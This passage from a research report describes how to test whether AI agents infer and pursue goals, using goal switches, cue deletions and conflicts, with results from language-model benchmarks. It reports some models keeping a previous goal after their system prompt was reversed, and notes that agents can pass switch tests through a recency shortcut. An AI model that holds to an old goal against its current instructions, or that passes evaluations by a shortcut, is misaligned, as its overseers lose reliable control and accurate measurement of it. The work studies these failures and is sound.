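An adaptation score that averages over all later rounds hides the delay. Run and Ding define a recovery time instead. If the change comes at time τ, and J is the agent's performance at each step, then

$$T_{\mathrm{rec}}=\min\Big\{k\ge 0:\ \frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}J_{\tau+k+i}\ \ge\ \alpha\,\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}J^{*}_{\tau+k+i}\Big\}$$

Here J* is the performance of an oracle that knows the current goal, α is the fraction of J* that counts as recovery, and w is the number of steps to average over. In the grid, a sensible J is the share of episodes in which the agent touches the right block in a given round, so an oracle always scores 1. With α = 0.9 and w = 3, the agent has recovered at the first round that starts a three-round stretch with an average J of at least 0.9. Counting touches rather than rewards avoids noise from the 80% reward probability.

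The tester should record persistence separately from recovery, as the share of touches that go to the old block. An agent that still touches red every time and an agent that now touches blocks at random have both failed to recover, but only the second has abandoned the old goal.

Neither measure alone shows that an agent has a fixed goal, because several kinds of agent can keep touching red after a hidden switch. One kind simply learns slowly. Suppose red was the right block in 99% of training episodes, and the agent treats each result as weak evidence, as though the right block gave a reward 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. Each failure then divides the agent's odds that red is right by 1.5, so it needs twelve more failures than successes before it stops favoring red, which takes about 20 rounds.

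Another is an agent that has never trained on switches. In episodes with a constant goal, the rule "use the first five rounds to decide, then repeat that choice" earns nearly as much as the ideal policy. An agent with this rule infers its goal in every episode but ignores later evidence. The table shows roughly how many rounds each agent would take to prefer blue, depending on when blue becomes the right block.

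| Agent | Blue right from round one | Blue right after 5 rounds of red | Blue right after 20 rounds of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always touches red | Never | Never | Never |
| Slow learner that starts 99% sure of red | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Decides in the first five rounds, then repeats | 2 | Never | Never |
| Ideal learner that expects no change | 2 | 7 | 22 |
| Ideal learner that expects a 5% chance per round | 2 | 3 | 3 |

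If the tester switches the goal after 20 rounds and watches for ten more, the first four agents usually all behave as if they want only red. The tester can tell them apart by switching early, testing with blue from the start, and watching for much longer after the switch.

The row an agent is likely to fall in depends on its training. Run and Ding suggest checking whether a training set includes cases where previously useful evidence becomes invalid, and whether the agent gets more reward by changing its behaviour in those cases. They argue that without such cases, scale alone is unlikely to produce reliable adaptation to change. So if an agent trained only on constant goals fails a switch test, that is weak evidence about whether it infers goals at all. Run and Ding also warn that an agent can pass the test by relying only on recent events. Switching back to the first goal later in the episode,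 or mixing in episodes without a switch, makes that shortcut less reliable.

A designer can also compare the goal change with a change of physics at the same moment. The designer runs an episode up to round 20, copies the full state of the world and the agent's memory, and continues it in three ways: with nothing changed, with the colours swapped, and with a new wind. Since all three copies have the same past, any difference between them comes from the change. An agent that soon corrects for the wind but keeps touching red can revise what it remembers. One that recovers from neither change may have a memory that is hard to update, so its persistence on red is weak evidence about its goal. The robot hand that recovered when its simulator redrew the physics passed only the part of this test that changes the physics.

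The delays still need separate baselines. When a wind starts up in still air, a single push reveals it. When an east wind dies down, each step without a push halves the odds that it is still blowing, so a learner that was 99% sure of the wind needs seven steps to conclude that it has probably stopped. Either way, an ideal agent detects the change within about a round, much sooner than it could learn about the colour.

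*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used this kind of branching design with language-model agents. The agents handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice. The users' requests stayed the same, so this was a change in what actions do, which this report calls a physics change. After 40 turns, Ye split each run into three branches. In one, the same group kept working. In another, an earlier group worked again. In the third, only a group that had never worked before did. The table gives the share of turns in which the agent called no working tool.

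| Model | No change | Earlier group works again | New group works |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |

The first column shows that Gemini missed the working group just as often when nothing had changed, so its 17% is not evidence that the change hurt it. GPT-5.5 did best partly because it hedged by calling tools from other groups as well as the working one.

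Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. In the branches with a new group, the share of turns without a working tool fell to zero for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek but stayed high for Gemini (52%) and MiMo (44%). So at least two of the models could recognize the failures but had not been acting on them, which is another reason not to assume that a model that persists is unable to adapt.

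### Language models whose instructions change

In most tests that switch a language-model agent's goal, the agent is told the new goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input, set one of two goals: maximize profits or minimize the carbon emissions of the companies held. The two goals called for different stocks.

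In the goal-switching test, the prompt stated both goals and the rule for switching between them at the outset. The model had to cut emissions until the whole fund fell below a threshold, then turn immediately to profit. The first phase lasted 16 or 32 steps and the second lasted 10. Nobody told the model when it had reached the threshold, but it could read that off the emissions figures. It did not have to infer the goals themselves.

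In the goal-reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions, without adding a message to announce the change, and let the model continue for 10 steps. The model could again see its goal in the prompt, but its history now contained 15 steps of pursuing the opposite goal.

They measured drift at each step by comparing the money in stocks that served the current goal, B_sys, with the money in stocks that served the other one, B_mis:

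$$GD = 0.5-0.5\,\frac{B_{sys}-B_{mis}}{B_{total}}$$

Drift is 0 if all the money goes toward the current goal and 1 if none does. In the reversal test, a model counted as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the old goal over the last ten steps exceeded 0.8. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

| Model | Drift after a 16-step first phase | Drift after a 32-step first phase | After the prompt was reversed |
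|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Close to 0 | Low | Adopted the new goal reliably |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without thinking | Close to 0 | Low | Adopted the new goal reliably |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | Close to 0 | Noticeable | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Noticeable | Noticeable | Consistently kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Noticeable | Noticeable | Consistently kept the old goal |

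"Thinking" here means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the study, could miss the switch and keep buying low-emission stocks. The newer models all recognized that the second phase had begun, including those that then drifted.

Part of that drift comes from how it is measured. In some runs, Qwen3-235B put each new budget into profitable stocks but kept the green ones it already held, although its instructions were to use all its money. If every step brings the same budget and stocks keep their value, a model that does this after 32 green steps and 10 profit steps ends with 32 of its 42 budgets in green stocks, a drift of 0.76. With only 16 green steps, drift is 16 out of 26, or 0.62. Longer first phases would therefore produce more drift even if every new purchase followed the new goal. Menon and colleagues count the unsold stocks as drift,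 which is fair given the instructions, but testers who want to know the model's current goal should also score new purchases separately.

In the reversal test, the researchers replaced the old prompt, so the model no longer saw the instruction to pursue profit, but its record of 15 profit-seeking steps still pointed to that goal. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" A model that kept pursuing profit may not have noticed the new prompt, or may have taken its own record as better evidence of what the fund wanted. Menon and colleagues could not tell which.

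In other benchmarks, the user announces the change in their next message. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents 60% of the way through tasks on websites and counted how many more actions they needed. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 50% of tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Within thirty actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38%, DeepSeek V3.1 in 30%, Qwen3 in 26% and Mistral Large 3 in 23%. When the user corrected a mistaken request, Opus's success rate passed 50% within about fifteen actions. For most models, agents that never received the correction stayed near zero, so the success of the interrupted runs depended on the message.

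In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), customers changed their aims during a conversation with a service agent. In airline bookings, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the shifts, compared with 48.6% for a Gemini model. These benchmarks are useful for evaluating agents that serve people, but in the grid they correspond to changing the lamp.

### Language models when the rewards change silently

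Bandit tasks come closer to the hidden switch. The agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, that give rewards with hidden probabilities, and at some point the better arm becomes the worse one. The agent can detect the change only from its results. *S1CogBench* (2026) measured how often models chose the new best arm in the first five trials after a reversal and again in trials 15 to 19. Three models improved a great deal: Intern went from 42.0% to 91.3%, Jev from 36.7% to 85.0%, and Nox, which started highest, from 55.3% to 82.7%. They changed their choices in the direction the results justified, as an agent inferring its goal would. Four others, including Llama and Qwen, reached only 42.7% to 55.0% in the later trials.

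Another model, Minitaur, chose the same arm on all 800 trials because the probability it gave that arm stayed above one half, ranging from 0.56 to 0.93. Judged by its choices alone, Minitaur would look entirely insensitive to its situation. A tester who can see the probabilities can detect a response too weak to change those choices, but a change in the probabilities doesn't by itself show that rewards caused the change.

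*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, with the same odds as the example above. One arm gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after trial 50. Centaur showed only a weak reversal effect, and some runs showed none. An ideal learner that expected no change would also have been slow to switch. After 50 trials it would have had a surplus of about 30 rewards, and it would have needed about 52 more trials to prefer the other arm. But this explanation doesn't fit Centaur well, because its training data included a task with several reversals.

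Models also stick with one choice when there has been no switch. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), both arms always had the same chance of reward. At the most predictable output setting, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 changed arms after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The models had almost always picked the arm labelled X on the first trial, and a few early wins were enough to keep them there. If X had been the rewarded arm before a switch, this habit would have looked like persistence with the old goal. Swapping the labels, or starting half the grid episodes with blue as the right block, shows whether the agent is sticking with the previously rewarded choice or with a preference it had from the start.

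## What does removing or contradicting a goal cue show?

A tester can also keep the reward function fixed and change what the agent observes about it. Suppose the agent in the grid touches blue while the lamp shines blue and its last touch of blue earned a point. The agent could be following the lamp, the point, or neither, and changing each cue separately shows which.

The counterfactual test compares runs that differ in a single goal cue. The tester pauses an episode, copies the world and the agent's history, edits the cue in one copy and lets both continue. *EVOKE* (2026) uses the same operation in training, replacing the goal while keeping the situation, history and available actions fixed, and calls it a goal intervention. For example, a web agent at a checkout page should place the order if its goal is to buy now, and return to the cart if its goal is to revise the selection.

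For a policy π and a history h in which the cue c takes the edited value c′, the effect on the agent's next choice is

$$\Delta=\pi(\text{blue}\mid h,c)-\pi(\text{blue}\mid h,c')$$

The tester can delete the cue, replace it with its value from another episode, or pair it with a second cue that contradicts it.

### The lamp and the reward

Suppose blue is rewarded and the lamp shines blue. The tester steers every agent into the blue block in round one, so each has a record of touching blue and receiving a reward of 1. Before round two, the tester edits the lamp, the remembered reward or both. In the table, "guess" means the agent has no evidence and touches each colour half the time.

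| Lamp | Remembered reward for blue | Always touches red | Follows only the lamp | Uses only rewards | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | Red | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Dark | 1 | Red | Guess | Blue | Blue |
| Blue | Blank | Red | Blue | Guess | Blue |
| Dark | Blank | Red | Guess | Guess | Guess |
| Red | Blank | Red | Red | Guess | Red |
| Dark | 0 | Red | Guess | Red | Red |
| Red | 1 | Red | Red | Blue | Depends on training |

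The agent that uses both cues still touches blue after the tester deletes either one. So if deleting a cue has no effect, the agent may still use that cue when it is present, with another cue taking over when it is deleted. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) found a partial takeover in a transformer that answers a query after reading examples. Each item in the examples and the query has a reward value. Zeroing all the values cut accuracy to below 10%, but zeroing only the query's value left it above 40%, because the network had an alternative strategy. The reward in this experiment was a feature of an item and not a signal about the agent's own success, but the same takeover can happen when the cue is a lamp.

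The test in the last row measures how much weight the agent gives each cue, and an ideal agent's choice depends on how reliable the cues were in training. Suppose the lamp was right in 90% of training episodes, and the right block gives a reward 80% of the time and the wrong block 20%. If the lamp is red, the odds are 9 to 1 that red is the right block. One reward from blue divides those odds by four, to 2.25 to 1, so an ideal agent still touches red. A second reward from blue lowers them to 0.56 to 1, so it touches blue. If the lamp was right in every training episode, an ideal agent would keep touching red no matter how many rewards blue gave.

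Replacing a reward with 0 does not delete it, because a 0 means that the touch failed. In Fang and Rajan's records of random walks, most steps earn nothing, so a record full of zeros looks like a walk that has not yet found the reward. In the grid, the tester needs a separate symbol for "no information". The tester also has to run the edited history through the network again, because a recurrent memory already reflects the original reward.

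The agent's past choices can also reveal a reward the tester has deleted. If it touched red in round one and blue in rounds two and three, the switch is evidence that red failed. Blanking the rewards after round three would leave that evidence in place, so the tester should blank each reward as it arrives.

### The agent that followed its partner

A well-known conflict between two goal cues comes from an agent that DeepMind trained to learn by watching others. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield et al., 2023) describes a 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres, where the agent has to visit the spheres in a particular cyclic order. The simulator picks the order at random for each episode and does not reveal it. The agent gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. Following the order in reverse scores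 equally well, so with five spheres a random guess at the order has a one in twelve chance of being right.

The correct order for visiting the spheres is a hidden goal. The agent's evidence about it comes from its own rewards, which it observes, and in many episodes from a partner bot that visits the spheres in that order. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue after the partner had left. It still did well several 900-step periods later, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps.

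Bhoopchand and colleagues ran a substitution test borrowed from research on social learning in animals. In pairs of episodes, the partner demonstrated either the correct order or its reverse, which earn the same reward. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed followed the order it had been shown. When the researchers removed the partner for a whole episode, the agent could not solve the task.

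Shah and colleagues then made the two cues conflict. They replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order and stayed for the whole episode. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next while observing the penalties, and scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. In Bhoopchand and colleagues' version, the partner demonstrated a wrong path and left halfway through the episode, and the agent kept repeating that path alone.

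The agent's target changes from episode to episode according to what it observes, so it does infer a goal. But it takes its evidence from the partner and ignores the rewards. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as imitating the demonstration, which fits the same behaviour. The partner corresponds to the lamp in the table, and the agent follows only that cue.

Several features of the training explain this. The partners were near-perfect, so copying one was almost always right. An agent with a correct partner was penalized only when it strayed from the partner's route, and it could correct this by following more closely. The network was also trained to predict the partner's position, which made it attend to the partner. Without that objective, or without a partner, agents in a five-sphere world scored nothing. Those that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres, because trying them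 out brought too many penalties before it brought enough reward.

The training schedule also mattered. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much an agent gained from its partner with

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

E is the partner's score, and the A terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, absent, or present for the first half only. The metric is itself a deletion test. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores E, 0 and E/2 in those three conditions, so its value on the metric is 0.75. An agent that also remembers gets 1, and one that doesn't need the partner gets 0.

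In a small, empty world with four spheres, an agent trained by the same method learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by experiment. At that last stage, CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent that followed wrong partners had trained in worlds that grew larger and rougher as it improved, at a pace that kept CT between 0.75 and 0.85. That schedule may have kept it at the stage where a partner is worth copying, but it may also have kept following because experimenting is harder in large worlds.

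As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with unreliable partners, including some with other objectives. In the grid, this corresponds to a lamp that is sometimes wrong. They also suggest moving the spheres when the partner leaves, while keeping their order. An agent that had learned the order would then go to the spheres' new positions instead of following a memorized route to the old ones.

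### Deleting the reward input

Experiments that leave out the reward have given opposite results. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on recordings of expert play in MiniHack, a set of dungeon games. At test time, the transformers read one or more expert demonstrations of an unfamiliar task and then played it. Versions trained without rewards did about as well on five new tasks as versions trained with them, and slightly better on some.

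The demonstrations came from the same level that the network then had to play, so they already showed it an expert's path to the goal. Raparthy and colleagues had also discarded training recordings in which the expert failed, and the main reward was a single point for success. Nearly every remaining recording therefore ended with the same reward, which carried almost no information. On two test tasks, which were larger versions of a maze from training, the network scored well but seldom copied the demonstrated actions, so its weights must have supplied part of the solution.

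*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called MetaSTAR on harder problems. In some tasks the agent has to find a simulated cheetah's target speed, and in another a point has to find a rarely rewarded place on a semicircle. The paper compares the full agent with a variant that doesn't observe the previous reward. It tests both offline, where the agent infers the task from stored recordings, and online, where the agent has to rely on experience it collects itself.

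Without the previous reward, the cheetah with frequent rewards did clearly worse offline and worse still online. The cheetah with sparse rewards also did noticeably worse. The point's loss was fairly small offline but substantial online.

The pattern depends on whether anything besides the reward identified the task. The offline recordings for each task came from an agent trained on that task, so its movements hinted at the goal, as the two experts' touches did in the grid. When an agent has just started exploring, its movements contain no information about a target it hasn't found. The offline recordings also included the collecting agent's early, unskilled attempts, which is probably why its movements could not fully replace the reward.

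*Vintix* (2025) is closer to MetaSTAR's online test. It trains a transformer on recordings of gradual improvement, then lets it improve through its own trials. On simulated robot-arm tasks, a variant trained without rewards improved more slowly and reached a lower final level of performance. When a recording mixes poor attempts with good ones, the rewards show which attempts to repeat.

These experiments seem to compare separately trained networks instead of deleting the reward after training. A network trained without rewards can learn to rely on other cues, so its score measures how replaceable the reward is. Deleting the reward after training measures how much a particular network depends on it. These measurements can disagree. For example, in a grid with a perfect lamp, an agent trained without rewards would score 10, but an agent trained with both cues might have learned to use rewards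 and might play badly when they are removed.

### Moving or removing the goal object

An agent that sees its goal object, such as a coin or a piece of cheese, may be using the object's position, its appearance or neither. To find out, the tester can remove the object, move it or change how it looks.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with agents that had a recurrent memory. When the researchers made the coin invisible, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward as when they could see it. These agents evidently reached coins by accident on their way to the end, and giving them memory did not prevent this.

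In another of their games, the reason for a subgoal disappeared during the episode. An agent on a grid collects apples for points and loses a point each time it collides with one of the monsters chasing it. Shields earn nothing but destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which had experienced monster-free periods, behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes. The absence of monsters was a cue that shields were now useless, and only agents that had experienced it had learned to use it.

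Language models can show a similar pull. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent moved through grid worlds, some with a locked door. The agent always fetched the key when it needed one, but it also picked up the key in 17% of runs where the key had no use. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent would have crossed the same cell if it had been empty. In CoinRun, making the coin invisible provides this baseline.

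To remove the effect of the cheese on their maze network, Mini and colleagues recorded its activations with and without the cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. In 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese where the route to it split from the route to the top right corner. The network often carried on towards the corner as if it could not see the cheese. Adding the difference instead had no effect.

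Editing the 11 channels that track the cheese was somewhat better at sending the mouse to a chosen spot than editing one channel, but moving the cheese there worked better than either. The network must therefore track the cheese in other ways too, so disabling the 11 channels would not have removed all its information about the goal.

A test can also put a goal object's features in conflict. Langosco and colleagues did this with colour and shape by giving agents a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Such a test needs many trained agents, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found differences between seeds.

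*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the newest test of this kind, which changes the direction given to a simulated wheeled robot to guide it to its goal in a U-shaped maze. The robot succeeded in 45.8% of runs with the correct direction and 0.2% with the reversed one. Success also fell substantially when the robot received the direction for a different goal, a sideways direction or a zero. The robot was therefore told its goal and depended on that input. But success at the original goal would also fall if the changed input merely confused the robot. Counting how often it reached the different goal when given that goal's direction would show whether it could still navigate competently.

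### Confusion or a change of goal

The main objection to deletion tests is that they can produce inputs the agent never encountered in training. If the lamp was lit in every training episode, a dark lamp is as strange as a flickering one, and an agent that wanders off may be confused rather than missing a cue. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) raises the same problem for sequence models with masked inputs. An ideal predictor that loses a cue c averages over the values it might have had, given everything else it knows, x:

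$$p(\phi\mid x)=\sum_c p(\phi\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

When the lamp is dark and the agent has made no touches yet, this gives each colour a probability of one half. If the cue was never missing during training, training gave the network no incentive to compute this average.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted random parts of the record that language-model agents keep during a long task. Removing 10% lowered the average score on coding tasks from 0.69 to 0.55 but raised it on security tasks from 0.44 to 0.72. If deleting reward entries produced changes of that size, a tester would need to delete other entries as a comparison before attributing the changes to the rewards.

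One answer is to substitute natural values, as the two-direction test with the partner did. Each direction was familiar and correct. Mini and colleagues did something similar inside the maze network by copying in activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, 11% of moves changed, which estimates the disturbance from the copying itself. When the cheese was elsewhere, 40% changed. The difference of 29 percentage points is a better measure of the cheese's effect than the full 40%.

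Natural values don't fully solve the problem for conflict tests, because familiar values can still form a new combination. An agent whose lamp was always right has seen red lamps and rewards for touching blue, but never together. The anti-expert was also a new combination. An agent that responds badly to one may have a wrong goal or no settled response, so the tester also has to check whether the agent is still skilled.

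The partner-following agent passed this check because it still found its way around obstacles and stayed close to the anti-expert. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In a puck-pushing task in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the robot still touched the puck often, so it kept at least that part of its skill.

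In the grid, deleting a physics cue serves as a control. Suppose the agent has learned both the wind and the rewarded colour. In one copy of the episode, the tester blanks the remembered rewards. In another, the tester blanks the same number of entries from moves in which the wind pushed the agent. The two deletions should have separate effects.

| Edit | Which block the agent touches | How directly it gets there |
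|---|---|---|
| Blank the rewards, agent uses them | Guesses | Unchanged |
| Blank the rewards, agent ignores them | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Blank the pushes, agent uses them | Unchanged | Less directly, until it feels the wind again |
| Either edit, agent is confused | Erratic | Less directly |

If blanking the rewards changes only which block the agent chooses, and blanking the pushes changes only its route, then confusion is a poor explanation for either result. The lamp must stay dark throughout, because it would otherwise hide the effect of blanking the rewards. The wind must be strong enough that blanking the pushes has a visible effect.

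A tester could instead train the agent with occasional missing cues, as *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* suggests for sequence models. Blanks would then be familiar, but the training would also change what the agent learns. Suppose the lamp is always right when lit and goes dark in 10% of training episodes. In the dark episodes, an agent averages 5 points if it ignores rewards and 9.5 if it uses them. Over all episodes, using rewards adds an average of 0.45 points out of 10, five times what it adds when the lamp is wrong 1% of the time. Training with a lamp that sometimes goes dark may therefore produce an agent that checks its rewards, but the tester wanted to study an agent trained with a lamp that never failed, which had nothing to gain from checking them.
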